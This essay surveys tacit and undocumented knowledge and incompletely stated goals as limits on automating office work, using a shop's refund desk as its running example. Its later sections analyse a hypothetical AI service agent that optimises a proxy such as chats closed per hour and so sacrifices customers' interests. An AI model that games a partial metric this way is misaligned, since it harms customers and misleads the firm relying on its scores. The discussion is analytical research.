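# Tacit Knowledge and Poorly Specified Objectives as Limits on Automating Business Work

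## Tacit knowledge, job descriptions and ill-defined tasks

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and sociologists, management scholars and economists later took it up. It matters for automation because firms usually automate work from a description of it, such as a policy or a process manual. If skilled people rely on knowledge the description omits, software that follows the description will do part of the job badly. A related problem arises when whoever assigns the work states only part of what they want. Firms now face both problems when they give office work to AI systems, and both are easy to see in customer service, which firms automated early.

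Suppose a customer who has bought from an online shop for eleven years asks for a refund on a coffee grinder. The shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and she is writing on day 41. The written policy covers much of the case, including the deadline, the condition the grinder must be in, the card that receives the money, and the amount above which a supervisor must approve the refund.

An experienced service representative knows more than this. She knows that the courier marks parcels as delivered when they reach the local depot, so a customer on day 41 by the courier's record may have had the parcel for only 37 days. She also knows that her supervisor nearly always approves an exception for a customer of more than five years, and that the finance team queries refunds coded "other" but never those coded "goodwill". Nobody on the team has written these things down, though any of them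 could do so in an afternoon.

She also reads the customer's four-line message, judges that the customer is embarrassed to be asking, guesses that a flat refusal would lose the customer, and words the reply so that the exception does not sound like a new rule. If a colleague asked how she could tell, she would probably mention the tone, which would be true but would not enable the colleague to do the same.

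### Polanyi's definition

Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that a skilled performer observes "rules which are not known as such to the person following them". *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) opens with his best-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is that we can pick out an acquaintance's face among a million others but usually cannot say how.

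In an article of the same year, *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi explained why people struggle to put such knowledge into words. A person attends to one thing by relying on many others that she is not attending to. A cyclist, for example, watches the road while relying on a stream of small muscular corrections. Polanyi called her awareness of the road focal and her awareness of the corrections subsidiary, and he argued that shifting attention from the road to the corrections harms the performance. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. This is a reason to expect thin answers when a firm interviews its experts, because the interviewer asks them to describe things they normally rely on without attending to them.

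The bicycle also shows that a correct rule can be useless to the person who needs the skill. To recover from a lean of angle α at speed v, Polanyi noted, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v²/α

so that a faster rider needs a wider curve and a bigger lean needs a tighter one. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this. Polanyi concluded that explicit knowledge "must rely on being tacitly understood and applied", and gave the case of someone who learns a driving manual by heart without ever having seen a car. The manual helps, but only as the learner works out in practice what its sentences refer to. A refund policy is in the same position: somebody still has to see that a grumble about a noisy grinder is a request for money back.

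*Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, finds a weak and a strong reading in Polanyi. On the weak reading, a skill has rules that people can follow without needing to state them, while on the strong reading nobody could state them. Polanyi moved between the two. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but held that they are always incomplete because the learner must still find the knack of coordinating these acts. Tacit knowledge limits a firm much more if the strong reading is right, because no amount of research would then recover the rules, whereas enough research would under the weak reading.

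Even on the strong reading, tacit knowledge can be learned. Polanyi relied on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but could not identify which syllables they were, so they had learned something from examples that they could not put into words. Programmers who had to write out every rule could not use examples in this way, which is why the economist David Autor saw a limit on automation in what he named Polanyi's paradox, the fact that people can do tasks whose rules they cannot state. Large language models, the systems behind current AI products that produce text, do learn from examples. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the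 philosopher Martin Davies. Polanyi addressed only whether people can explain a skill, which is a separate question from whether a machine can learn it.

### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades studying how scientists pass skills to one another, and came to think that the term "tacit knowledge" covered several different things. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts an early case, in which Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new design of laser in the 1970s. He found that no group succeeded from written sources alone, and that every group that did succeed had talked to people who already had a working laser.

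Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says that much of the knowledge shared in those conversations was tacit for no deep reason. Some people were keeping secrets, and others did not realise what the listener needed to hear. He calls this relational tacit knowledge, and it can become explicit, at least a bit at a time, once somebody asks the right question. The courier's habit of marking parcels early is an example.

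Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Collins puts cycling, the most famous example of tacit knowledge, in this category, and he thinks science could in principle make all such knowledge explicit. A robot with fast enough reactions might balance on a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula, even though no human can.

Collins applies the hard limit only to collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds and its members acquire by living in it. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baking, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable comes from the society that eats the bread. What counts as fair treatment of a loyal customer is a similar judgement, and it shifts as the company and its customers change. Collins says nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small steps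 from present science will not be enough. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, a physician's review of Collins's book, goes further and says that nobody can ever make it wholly explicit.

Henry also roughly indicates how common each kind is. He and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor, played the recordings back to the doctors and patients, and asked what they had been thinking. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things people had simply not noticed at the time. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write down what experts know, but the method favours this result because an interview can only collect what people manage to say.

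Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, apply the idea of group knowledge to AI. In their example, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and ignored it. Some of their reasons were facts an outsider could look up, such as the author's thin record. Others, such as the paper's style, drew on years spent in a small community that settles most things in conversation. Collins and Thorne argue that language models, which build on written text, cannot or currently do not reach that conversation. The argument also applies to companies, except that much office talk takes place by email and text, which Collins and Thorne count as a continuation of talk among people who already know each other. A firm could give those messages to a model,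 but it has no such record of what colleagues settle in the corridor.

### Tacit and undocumented knowledge

Collins's relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because nobody has written it down, though someone could, so a plainer name for it is undocumented knowledge. Its opposite is codified knowledge, which already exists as text, rules, data or code. In *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, the economist Pedro Serôdio likewise distinguishes knowledge that stays unwritten because recording it is not worth the effort from knowledge that stays unwritten because it depends on perception or on judgement in context that does not break down into rules.

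Undocumented knowledge and tacit knowledge limit automation in different ways. With undocumented knowledge, the limit is cost. A firm can pay someone to sit with the refund team and take notes, and it will do so when the gain exceeds the expense, so the limit loosens as interviewing and note-taking get cheaper. A written account of tacit knowledge stays incomplete however much is added to it, so the firm has to supply examples or practice, or keep a person in the job.

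An outsider can't easily distinguish knowledge that experts cannot express from knowledge they have never written down. Serôdio gives the example of chip manufacturers copying a process to a new plant. Even with identical machines and written procedures, the share of working chips can start out tens of percentage points lower, which he attributes to the diagnostic intuition of experienced engineers. He may be right, but the same gap would appear whether the engineers had intuitions they could not express or knew many small facts they had never noted. Collins says that all his kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person who lacks them, because the remedy is always time with someone who knows. A workable test is to ask the expert, write down the answer and give it to a newcomer. If the newcomer can now do the job, the knowledge was only undocumented.

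### What job descriptions and O*NET record

A manager or a personnel specialist usually writes a job description, often by editing the previous one. It lists duties, qualifications and a reporting line, and often ends with a phrase like "other duties as assigned". The firm uses it to advertise the post, set the pay grade and judge performance, but doesn't expect a new employee to learn the work from it.

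Researchers who study whole economies use a more systematic source, the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It describes more than 900 occupations by their tasks, skills, abilities and working conditions. The programme samples workplaces and then workers within them, who fill in questionnaires on how important each task is and how often they do it. Occupational experts answer instead where such workers are hard to find, and trained analysts rate some of the abilities. Career advisers and economists both use the results. The economists score each task by whether software could perform it, then add up the scores to estimate how exposed an occupation is.

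The O*NET entry for customer service representatives includes resolving complaints by means such as exchanging goods, refunding money or adjusting bills. That line covers the entire coffee grinder case. It is accurate, but because it has to hold for every shop in the United States, it cannot include one courier's habits or one supervisor's leniency.

In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, the MIT economist Michael Piore argues that splitting a job into separate tasks and skills discards the relations between them and the setting that gives them their meaning. As a doctoral student, he had planned to compare the blueprints that came with new factory equipment, but he found that the installation was largely improvised. The workers who ran the machines understood them differently from the engineers and had great trouble explaining their understanding. Piore leaves open whether anyone could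 codify it. His observations are good evidence that a task list omits part of the work, but weaker evidence that the omitted part cannot be written down.

### Agents, instructions and goals

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or code. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the agent program or harness, does everything else. In the refund case, the program gives the model the customer's message, the policy and a list of available tools. The model requests an order lookup. The program runs the query and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text it works from. The model then requests another action or drafts a reply, and the cycle repeats until the case is closed.

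Information about the shop can reach the model only through its training, the material the program places in its context, and whatever its tools return, which may include a colleague's answer if a tool sends questions to a person. The courier's habit probably won't reach the model unless someone mentions it. The supervisor's leniency might, because several years of approved exceptions would show the pattern even though nobody ever stated it.

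An agent also needs to know what the requester wants. An underspecified instruction omits or blurs the goal, context or constraints the requester has in mind. For example, a manager might tell an agent to "sort out the grinder refund" without saying whether she wants a full refund or store credit, even though she knows which. The agent can resolve this by asking a single question, which researchers call a clarification request.

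Now suppose the manager asks for a new policy on late refunds that is fair to loyal customers. She doesn't yet know how much lost revenue loyalty is worth, or whether fairness to an eleven-year customer permits worse terms for someone who joined last month. If asked at the start, she would have to guess. She will form her answers as she sees drafts and watches what customers do, and her colleagues may never agree on whether the policy succeeded. This is an ill-defined problem, which is related to what Herbert Simon called ill-structured problems. Such a problem has no agreed test for when it is solved, or its goal becomes clear only during the work.

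A manager may be unable to describe the tone she wants in replies to customers but still immediately pick the better of two drafts. Her preference is tacit, so showing her examples works better than asking her to explain it.

Doubts about handing professional work to AI agents often combine two claims. The first is that agents fail at part of the work because it depends on knowledge that no document contains, either because nobody has written it down or because nobody can. The second is that agents do worse when the person assigning the work states the goal only in part, even if the agents have every relevant fact. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent with a complete file on the courier, the supervisor and the finance codes could still misinterpret an instruction to do right by good customers. And an agent with exact orders to refund anyone within 30 days of actual delivery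 would still refuse a customer whose parcel arrived 28 days ago if it relied on the courier's records, which put the delivery 32 days ago.

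## The economic argument that tacit knowledge limits automation

The belief that unwritten knowledge protects jobs from software comes largely from labour economics, and it is older than language models. Around 2000, economists were trying to explain why computers had transformed some jobs and barely touched others. David Autor and two colleagues traced the difference to what a programmer can write down, and Autor later built the answer around what he called Polanyi's paradox. The full argument has five steps:

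1. A computer performs a task by following instructions that fix in advance what to do in each situation.
2. A programmer can write those instructions only if somebody understands the task well enough to state its steps.
3. People do many things, especially things that need flexibility, judgement and common sense, without being able to state the steps.
4. Computers therefore cannot take over those tasks, however cheap computing becomes.
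5. Most work mixes tasks of both sorts, so cheap computing raises the value of the people who do what computers cannot.

The account of programming comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) developed the point about judgement and common sense.

### Routine tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane compared the computer to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched onto cards. A modern computer is far faster, but they argued that it still only executes stored instructions. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules.

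A routine task in this sense can be skilled or dull. Bookkeeping takes training, but much of it follows stated rules. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write rules for either, so both counted as nonroutine. The paper's examples of routine work include record-keeping, calculation and repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's, and its nonroutine examples include medical diagnosis, legal writing and selling.

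The economists put the idea into a production function, an equation for how much an economy produces from given inputs:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β, with β between 0 and 1

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital and L_N is nonroutine labour. The equation adds routine labour and computers together, so a firm can swap one for the other, and a routine worker can earn no more for a unit of work than a computer would cost. Nonroutine labour multiplies the contribution of these two inputs, so output is zero without it, and each extra computer raises what an hour of nonroutine labour produces. The equation therefore assumes that computers cannot do nonroutine work, and the model's conclusions about wages and employment follow from that assumption.

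Their data fit the predictions. They matched official descriptions of occupations to census and survey records for 1960 to 1998 and found that routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mostly in the industries that adopted computers fastest. They estimated that the change in tasks could account for 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Nearly half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same. This is good evidence about what computers did in those decades, but it can't show that the limit was permanent. The economists wrote only that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present".

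### Job polarisation

Autor used the paradox to explain a pattern that the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning had called job polarisation, in which employment grows in well-paid and badly paid jobs and shrinks in between. Workers at both ends of the pay scale do tasks that are hard to program. Managers and professionals solve problems and persuade people, while cleaners, cooks and home health aides adapt to untidy physical surroundings and deal with people face to face. Clerks and machine operators, in the middle of the pay scale, did more work that follows precise procedures, so computers replaced more of what they did.

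In the United States, sales, office, production and operative jobs made up 60% of employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-wage jobs also lost share in all 16 European Union economies that Autor reported on. The theory also offers an explanation for pay. Cheap information makes managers more productive but does little for cleaners, and many people can take up cleaning if its pay rises.

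Other forces could also have produced polarisation, which weakens it as evidence for the paradox. Autor listed trade, offshoring, the decline of unions and a falling minimum wage. The pattern also changed after 2000, when growth in the best-paid occupations slowed sharply. Autor doubted that computers had begun to replace professionals, because investment in computing had fallen at the same time. He suspected that the bursting of the technology bubble had caused the slowdown.

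### Autor's two ways around the paradox

Autor already thought in 2014 that a task might be automated even if nobody could state its rules. He described two methods that engineers used to automate such tasks.

Environmental control means changing the surroundings until the task no longer needs human flexibility. Robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians fit replacements because each broken windscreen is different. Amazon's Kiva robots moved whole shelves across a flat warehouse floor to human workers, who picked out the goods. Autor put Google's self-driving car in the same category and likened it to a train on invisible tracks. The car compared its sensor data with a detailed map that people had prepared by hand, and it signalled its human operator to take over when the road didn't match.

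The other method was machine learning, in which a program infers a statistical rule from examples. Nobody can write a definition of a chair that includes stools and excludes tables, but a program can learn from many labelled photographs which features make the label "chair" likely. Autor found that such systems gave inconsistent results. IBM's Watson had beaten champion players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but, in the same match, offered Toronto as a US city. He suspected that a program would struggle to infer what an object is for, however many photographs it had, and so might not identify why a traffic cone makes a poor seat. He reported that some computer scientists expected machine learning to match people, while others thought it would be right on average but miss the important exceptions. Autor concluded that the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgement and common sense "remain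 immense".

Much of this is now out of date. Autor's examples of tasks we understand only tacitly included identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph. An app for identifying birds appeared in 2015, and language models now routinely write persuasive paragraphs. Current models can also explain why nobody would want to sit on a traffic cone. Google's car project became Waymo, whose cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several cities. Autor said that an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic would defeat the car, and similar situations, such as road works and emergency scenes, can still cause trouble for driverless cars.

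Some of Autor's other predictions are still unresolved. He thought robots could not replace warehouse pickers with the technology of the time, and Amazon plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs, but over the coming decades. He also predicted that many middle-skill jobs would survive because they mix technical work with dealing with people. That prediction is about how tasks are combined within a job and does not depend on whether machines can learn tacit skills.

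Autor has since changed his mind about the paradox itself. In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, he and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson write that AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox" because it picks up unstated rules from data. AI usually cannot explain those rules to people, a reversal Autor calls Polanyi's revenge.

### Susskind's objection

In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, the Oxford economist Daniel Susskind (2018) says he thinks the argument was wrong from the start and that better technology only exposed the mistake. He begins with medical diagnosis and legal writing, which Autor, Levy and Murnane had listed as nonroutine. By 2018, software did some of both. Economists who noticed this usually defended the theory by saying that machine learning had uncovered the hidden rules people follow, so these tasks had been routine all along. Autor makes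 a similar argument in his 2014 paper, where he describes machines that infer "the rules that we tacitly apply".

Susskind replies that a machine may follow rules unlike any that a person uses. He cites a Stanford system that classified photographs of skin blemishes as cancerous or harmless about as accurately as dermatologists. It had learned from 129,450 past cases, and Susskind sees no reason to suppose that the patterns it found were the ones doctors rely on. He also cites AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which players had long regarded as a bad move, and it won the game. A later version learned only by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up tacit rules from human games.

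Susskind accepts Polanyi's distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge, but objects that a worker's inability to state her rules limits automation only if the machine must do the task her way. The older theory assumes this implicitly. Susskind proposes asking instead whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that someone could compose a routine by which a machine performs it, whether or not a human would follow that routine. The set of routinisable tasks changes over time, and the older theory becomes the special case in which the machine has to copy the person.

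I see little wrong with this logic, and Autor, Levy and Murnane had conceded part of it in a footnote. They pointed out that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

The philosopher John Danaher made a similar point in an early reply to Autor for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. He borrowed the author Jerry Kaplan's example of a robot painter, which could be a swarm of drones with spray nozzles and look nothing like a person on a ladder.

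Susskind's proposal is weak because it predicts very little. Calling a task routinisable means that someone could build a machine to do it, which is what a firm wants to find out. Some of his counterexamples are also less impressive than they sound. He cites a driverless car that appeared two years after the 2003 paper, but notes that it had a low level of autonomy. He also cites restaurant tablets to refute the claim that machines could not take orders, but the customer enters the order on the tablet, which is close to what Autor calls environmental control.

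Although he does not say so, his objection implies that experienced staff may be poor judges of which cases the software will get wrong. A machine that does a task by its own rules may make mistakes that no person would make, as Watson did with Toronto.

### What learning from examples requires

Susskind's objection means that a worker's inability to explain her skill no longer shows that the skill is safe from automation. A narrower limit remains, which depends on the examples and feedback a machine has to learn from. In a 2017 article in *Science*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell set out criteria for which tasks suited the machine learning of the time. Carnegie Mellon University counted 21 of them. Of those that Wladawsky-Berger (2018) summarises, the two most relevant here are that there should be a large digital set of examples pairing inputs with the right outputs, and that the task should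 give clear feedback against goals that someone can define.

Susskind's cases met both conditions. The Stanford system had labelled photographs, and the rules of Go determine who has won. A refund team meets the conditions less well. Its records contain the customer's message, the decision and the reply, but probably not the supervisor's spoken remark that settled the matter. The result is also hard to interpret, because a customer who never orders again might have resented the refusal or might simply not need another grinder.

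Some firms have better records, and one used its good agents' chats to train a customer-support assistant. Language models have also reduced the number of examples a firm needs, because they have already learned many skills from other people's text. A model can recognise embarrassment in a four-line message without examples from the shop's correspondence, but it could not learn the habits of the shop's courier from its general training.

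This nearly reverses the old order of difficulty. A programmer in 1995 could add a rule for the courier's habit once someone mentioned it, but could not write rules for reading the customer's tone. For a language model, reading the tone is often easier than accounting for an undocumented habit, and the missing fact may do more damage because the model has no sign that anything is missing. The economic argument was about tacit knowledge, but the part that still holds applies at least as much to undocumented knowledge.

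A firm can still use both of Autor's methods. Danaher observed that they work well together because a simplified environment also produces cleaner training data. The shop could require the courier to scan each parcel at the customer's door, which would make the undocumented fact irrelevant. It could also require staff to record a reason for every exception, which would give a model examples to learn from.

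### A job that is 90% documented

Suppose that software can do everything a firm has documented and nothing else. Whether a job with 90% documented work would then lose 90% of its staff depends on how easily the firm can separate the undocumented 10% from the rest.

Autor (2014) illustrates the cost of separating tasks with an example from technical support. A firm can have a database find the known faults and pay a person to read out the answers politely, but callers find this maddening because the person cannot solve a problem that isn't on the screen. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) presents a model in which the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how costly it is to split off the tasks that AI can do. A summary of a talk by Garicano at Princeton gives three reasons why splitting can be costly: the tasks may need close timing, doing one may provide knowledge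 for another, or the firm may be able to measure only their joint result.

For refunds, the important case is the one in which one task provides knowledge for another. In an illustrative example, a team handles 1,000 requests a month. Each takes 12 minutes of a representative's time at $30 an hour, so the team works 200 hours and costs $6,000. The written policy is enough to settle 900 ordinary requests correctly. The 100 hard requests depend on undocumented knowledge, and the representatives get them right. Software costs $0.50 a request and gets all the ordinary requests right, but it mishandles any hard request that it decides. Each of these mistakes costs the firm an average of $60 in lost business and work to fix the mistake.

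If the firm can reliably tell the two kinds of request apart, perhaps because every hard request comes from a customer who ticked a particular box, it sends 900 requests to the software for $450 and 100 to staff for $600. The total cost is $1,050, and staff hours fall by 90%.

Now suppose that the hard requests look ordinary on arrival. A representative discovers that one is hard only halfway through, when she opens the parcel's history and notices something odd about the date. The firm has three options:

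| Arrangement | Staff hours | Staff cost | Software cost | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 200 | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Clean separation | 20 | $600 | $450 | $0 | $1,050 |
| Hidden hard cases: software decides everything | 0 | $0 | $500 | $6,000 | $6,500 |
| Hidden hard cases: a person checks each request first | 110 | $3,300 | $450 | $0 | $3,750 |
| Hidden hard cases: software refers doubtful requests | 30 | $900 | $500 | $1,800 | $3,200 |

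Letting the software decide everything costs more than the original team, even though it gets 90% of requests right. If a person spends six minutes checking each request and another six finishing each hard one, the firm avoids the mistakes but still needs more than half of its original staff hours. In the last arrangement, the software refers 150 requests to staff, 70 of them hard and 80 of them false alarms, and mishandles the 30 hard ones it misses.

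The best choice depends on how much a mistake costs. If each mistake cost $100, referral would cost $4,400 and checking every request would be cheaper. If each cost $10, the firm would do best to let the software decide everything, for $1,500. The choice also depends on how many hard requests the software can recognise, which can improve without anyone writing down how to resolve them. An estimate based only on the share of documented tasks would be 90% for every row.

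The example assumes a fixed number of requests, but in many jobs the number would change. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the University of Toronto economist Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI does 90% of a job then everyone will do the other 10%. Gans thinks this can happen when lower prices bring in enough new customers, or when people use the time they save to do the remaining work better. A lawyer who no longer had to review documents might charge less to attract more clients and also spend more time on the remaining work. Refunds offer less room for growth, because cheaper handling would not produce ten times as many requests about late coffee grinders. The shop could still double the time its staff spend on each hard request, and under clean separation its total cost would rise only to $1,650.

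Firms can also redraw jobs. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models the context lost when people divide up work, and finds that a tightly bundled senior job can survive while the less expert job that used to handle the automated task disappears. At the shop, a senior representative might keep the exceptions while the firm stops hiring juniors. But juniors used to learn to recognize odd cases by handling hundreds of ordinary ones, and the economist Enrique Ide has modelled how automating entry-level work can interrupt such learning.

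### Removing the expert or the inexpert part

The effect on the remaining workers depends on which part of the job the software takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all of its tasks that machines have not taken over. They give the example of travel expenses, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows why she incurred each one. Automating the easier tasks makes the job harder to qualify for, so pay rises and fewer people do it. Automating the harder tasks lets more people do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls.

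Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with discrepancies to resolve. It took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, tracking and pricing, and left them with counting and stocking. By 2018 the number of accounting clerks had fallen from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real pay had risen from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. The number of inventory clerks had grown from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay had fallen from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, with pay and employment moving in opposite directions. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks, that firms needed fewer of them once each could do more.

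The theory allows two outcomes for the refund team. If software takes the ordinary requests, fewer representatives remain, and they handle only exceptions and earn more. If software learns to judge the exceptions and people only have to explain the decisions kindly to customers, the job becomes easier to enter and pays less. Autor and Thompson suspect that any partnership between people and AI in customer service may be brief, as it was in chess, where a human and a computer together beat either alone only until the computers improved.

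Their measure of expertise can miss unwritten knowledge because it scores a task by the words in its official description, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of expertise. The measure predicts wages well across occupations, but it can't count the courier's habit, which appears in no description. Even if a description included the skill of reading a customer's message, that skill would score low because anyone describing it would use ordinary words.

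## Why an incompletely stated objective is hard to pursue

An agent that knew everything the refund team knows would still have to work out what the manager wants. Researchers encountered this difficulty long before language models existed, both with computer programs that needed a precisely stated problem and with employees whose pay depended on a few measurable results.

### Problems without a test for success

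*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) sets out what would make a problem well structured. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution, which a machine can apply. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal, the states in between, the moves that connect them and anything it learns on the way. If it acts on the outside world, it must predict the effects accurately. All of this must take a practical amount of computation. Checking whether a request falls within 30 days of the recorded delivery date meets these requirements, but writing a late-refund policy that is fair to loyal customers does not, because there is no definite test for whether a policy is fair.

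Simon thought very few real problems qualify. Even chess doesn't, because no computer can search far enough to find the best move in most positions. A chess program instead picks the move that scores highest on an approximate formula, and that move may still lose the game. The formula is a proxy measure, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants.

Simon's main claim was that people solve ill-structured problems by turning them into a series of well-structured ones. An architect starts with little more than the size of the client's family and a budget. He divides the house into a floor plan, a structure and utilities, and then divides the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When he reaches the heating, he remembers it must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside, so for a while he has a problem with a clear test. The work is "well structured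 in the small, but ill structured in the large". Simon concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new methods for such problems, though it would need a large memory and a way to retrieve the relevant part at the right moment.

Current agents work roughly like this. An agent asked to write the refund policy could list past exceptions, compare what those customers spent afterwards and estimate the cost of a 45-day limit, and someone could check each step. But Simon also saw that the method can fail because the solution to one part can spoil another, and because some requirements are overlooked when nothing in the work brings them to mind. He quoted an account of Royal Navy battleship design in which some fourteen departments each contributed requirements and settled conflicts at round-table conferences.

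Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that some problems cannot acquire a test in this way. They called the problems that public policy planners face "wicked problems". Such a problem has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time or money. It also has no test of correctness, because people in a plural society disagree about what is fair.

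Simon treats the missing structure as information the solver hasn't yet retrieved, whereas Rittel and Webber think part of it doesn't exist. Companies have an advantage over city planners because somebody usually has the authority to decide. The Navy's Board could approve a design and end the argument, and the shop's owner can settle a refund policy the same way. Her decision gives an agent something to follow, but it doesn't show that the policy is fair. Without an agreed test, it is also hard to grade an agent's work on such problems.

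### Paying for the part that can be measured

When managers can't test whether a goal has been met, they often measure something they can count instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how this affects employees. They began with the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

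In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks, t₁ and t₂. Her personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total. She will put effort into both tasks only if

a₁ = a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for a little more attention to each task, and C′ is what that extra attention costs her. If the employer can't measure the second task, a₂ is zero. Any positive reward for the first task then draws all her attention there.

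Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, she does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This relies on the builder's own motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point and, within that range, will divide their time as the employer asks. An employer with two workers can also give one the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the rest.

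### What happens when a machine optimises a partial goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when giving a machine an incomplete objective is counterproductive. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. The machine's objective, the proxy, covers only J of these features (J < L), and the machine keeps changing the world to raise its score on the proxy.

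They proved that if this process settles, every feature omitted from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature in the objective, and score higher.

The person might still be better off overall if the gains were large enough. A second theorem says when they won't be. Her total utility eventually falls below any level she cares to name, whichever features the proxy covers, under these conditions:

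- More of any feature always raises her utility and always uses up resources.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states that give her at least a certain utility is compact, for every level of utility.)
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains.
- The proxy never changes, and the machine keeps going until it reaches or approaches the best possible score.

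Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the second condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. Their result assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, and that each extra unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

Suppose the shop scores a service agent on chats closed per hour and doesn't measure how many customers stay. The agent handles one chat at a time, so the 60 minutes in an hour limit how many it can close. Suppose also that each closed chat is worth $5 to the shop and each lost customer costs it $60.

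| Minutes per chat | Chats closed per hour | Customers lost per 100 chats | Value to the shop per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 2 | $19 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | $26 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | $12 |
| 3 | 20 | 12 | −$44 |

At six minutes per chat, ten chats bring in $50 and lose 0.4 customers on average, which costs $24. The agent's score improves in every row, but the shop's results improve only in the second. This early improvement is part of the danger, because a manager who checked the results after the first change would conclude that the measure worked.

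The example doesn't meet all the conditions of the second theorem. The shop's losses are limited because it can't lose more customers than it has. A software agent can also handle many chats at once, which makes time less scarce. The conflict then arises within each chat, since looking into a parcel's history or waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem is solved delays closing the chat.

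The condition about continued optimisation probably matters most for language models. The theorem applies to a company that trains an agent to maximise chats closed per hour, but not to one that only mentions the target in the agent's instructions, because the model then also draws on what it has learned elsewhere about good service. In that second case, the theorem can't be used to predict how far the agent will sacrifice customers' interests for speed.

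Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, so that any gain in its score is a real gain, but designers find this hard to arrange for features they haven't listed. The second is to update the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the machine changes the world slowly between updates and sacrifices omitted features only when doing so helps its score. For example, if repeat contacts (customers who return with the same problem) start to rise, the shop could include them in the agent's score.

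### Why people cope with vague instructions

Employees routinely receive incomplete instructions and usually manage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains this by comparing a machine's objective to a contract. Contracts omit things because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what the parties care about. Sometimes the parties also postpone details until they know more. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

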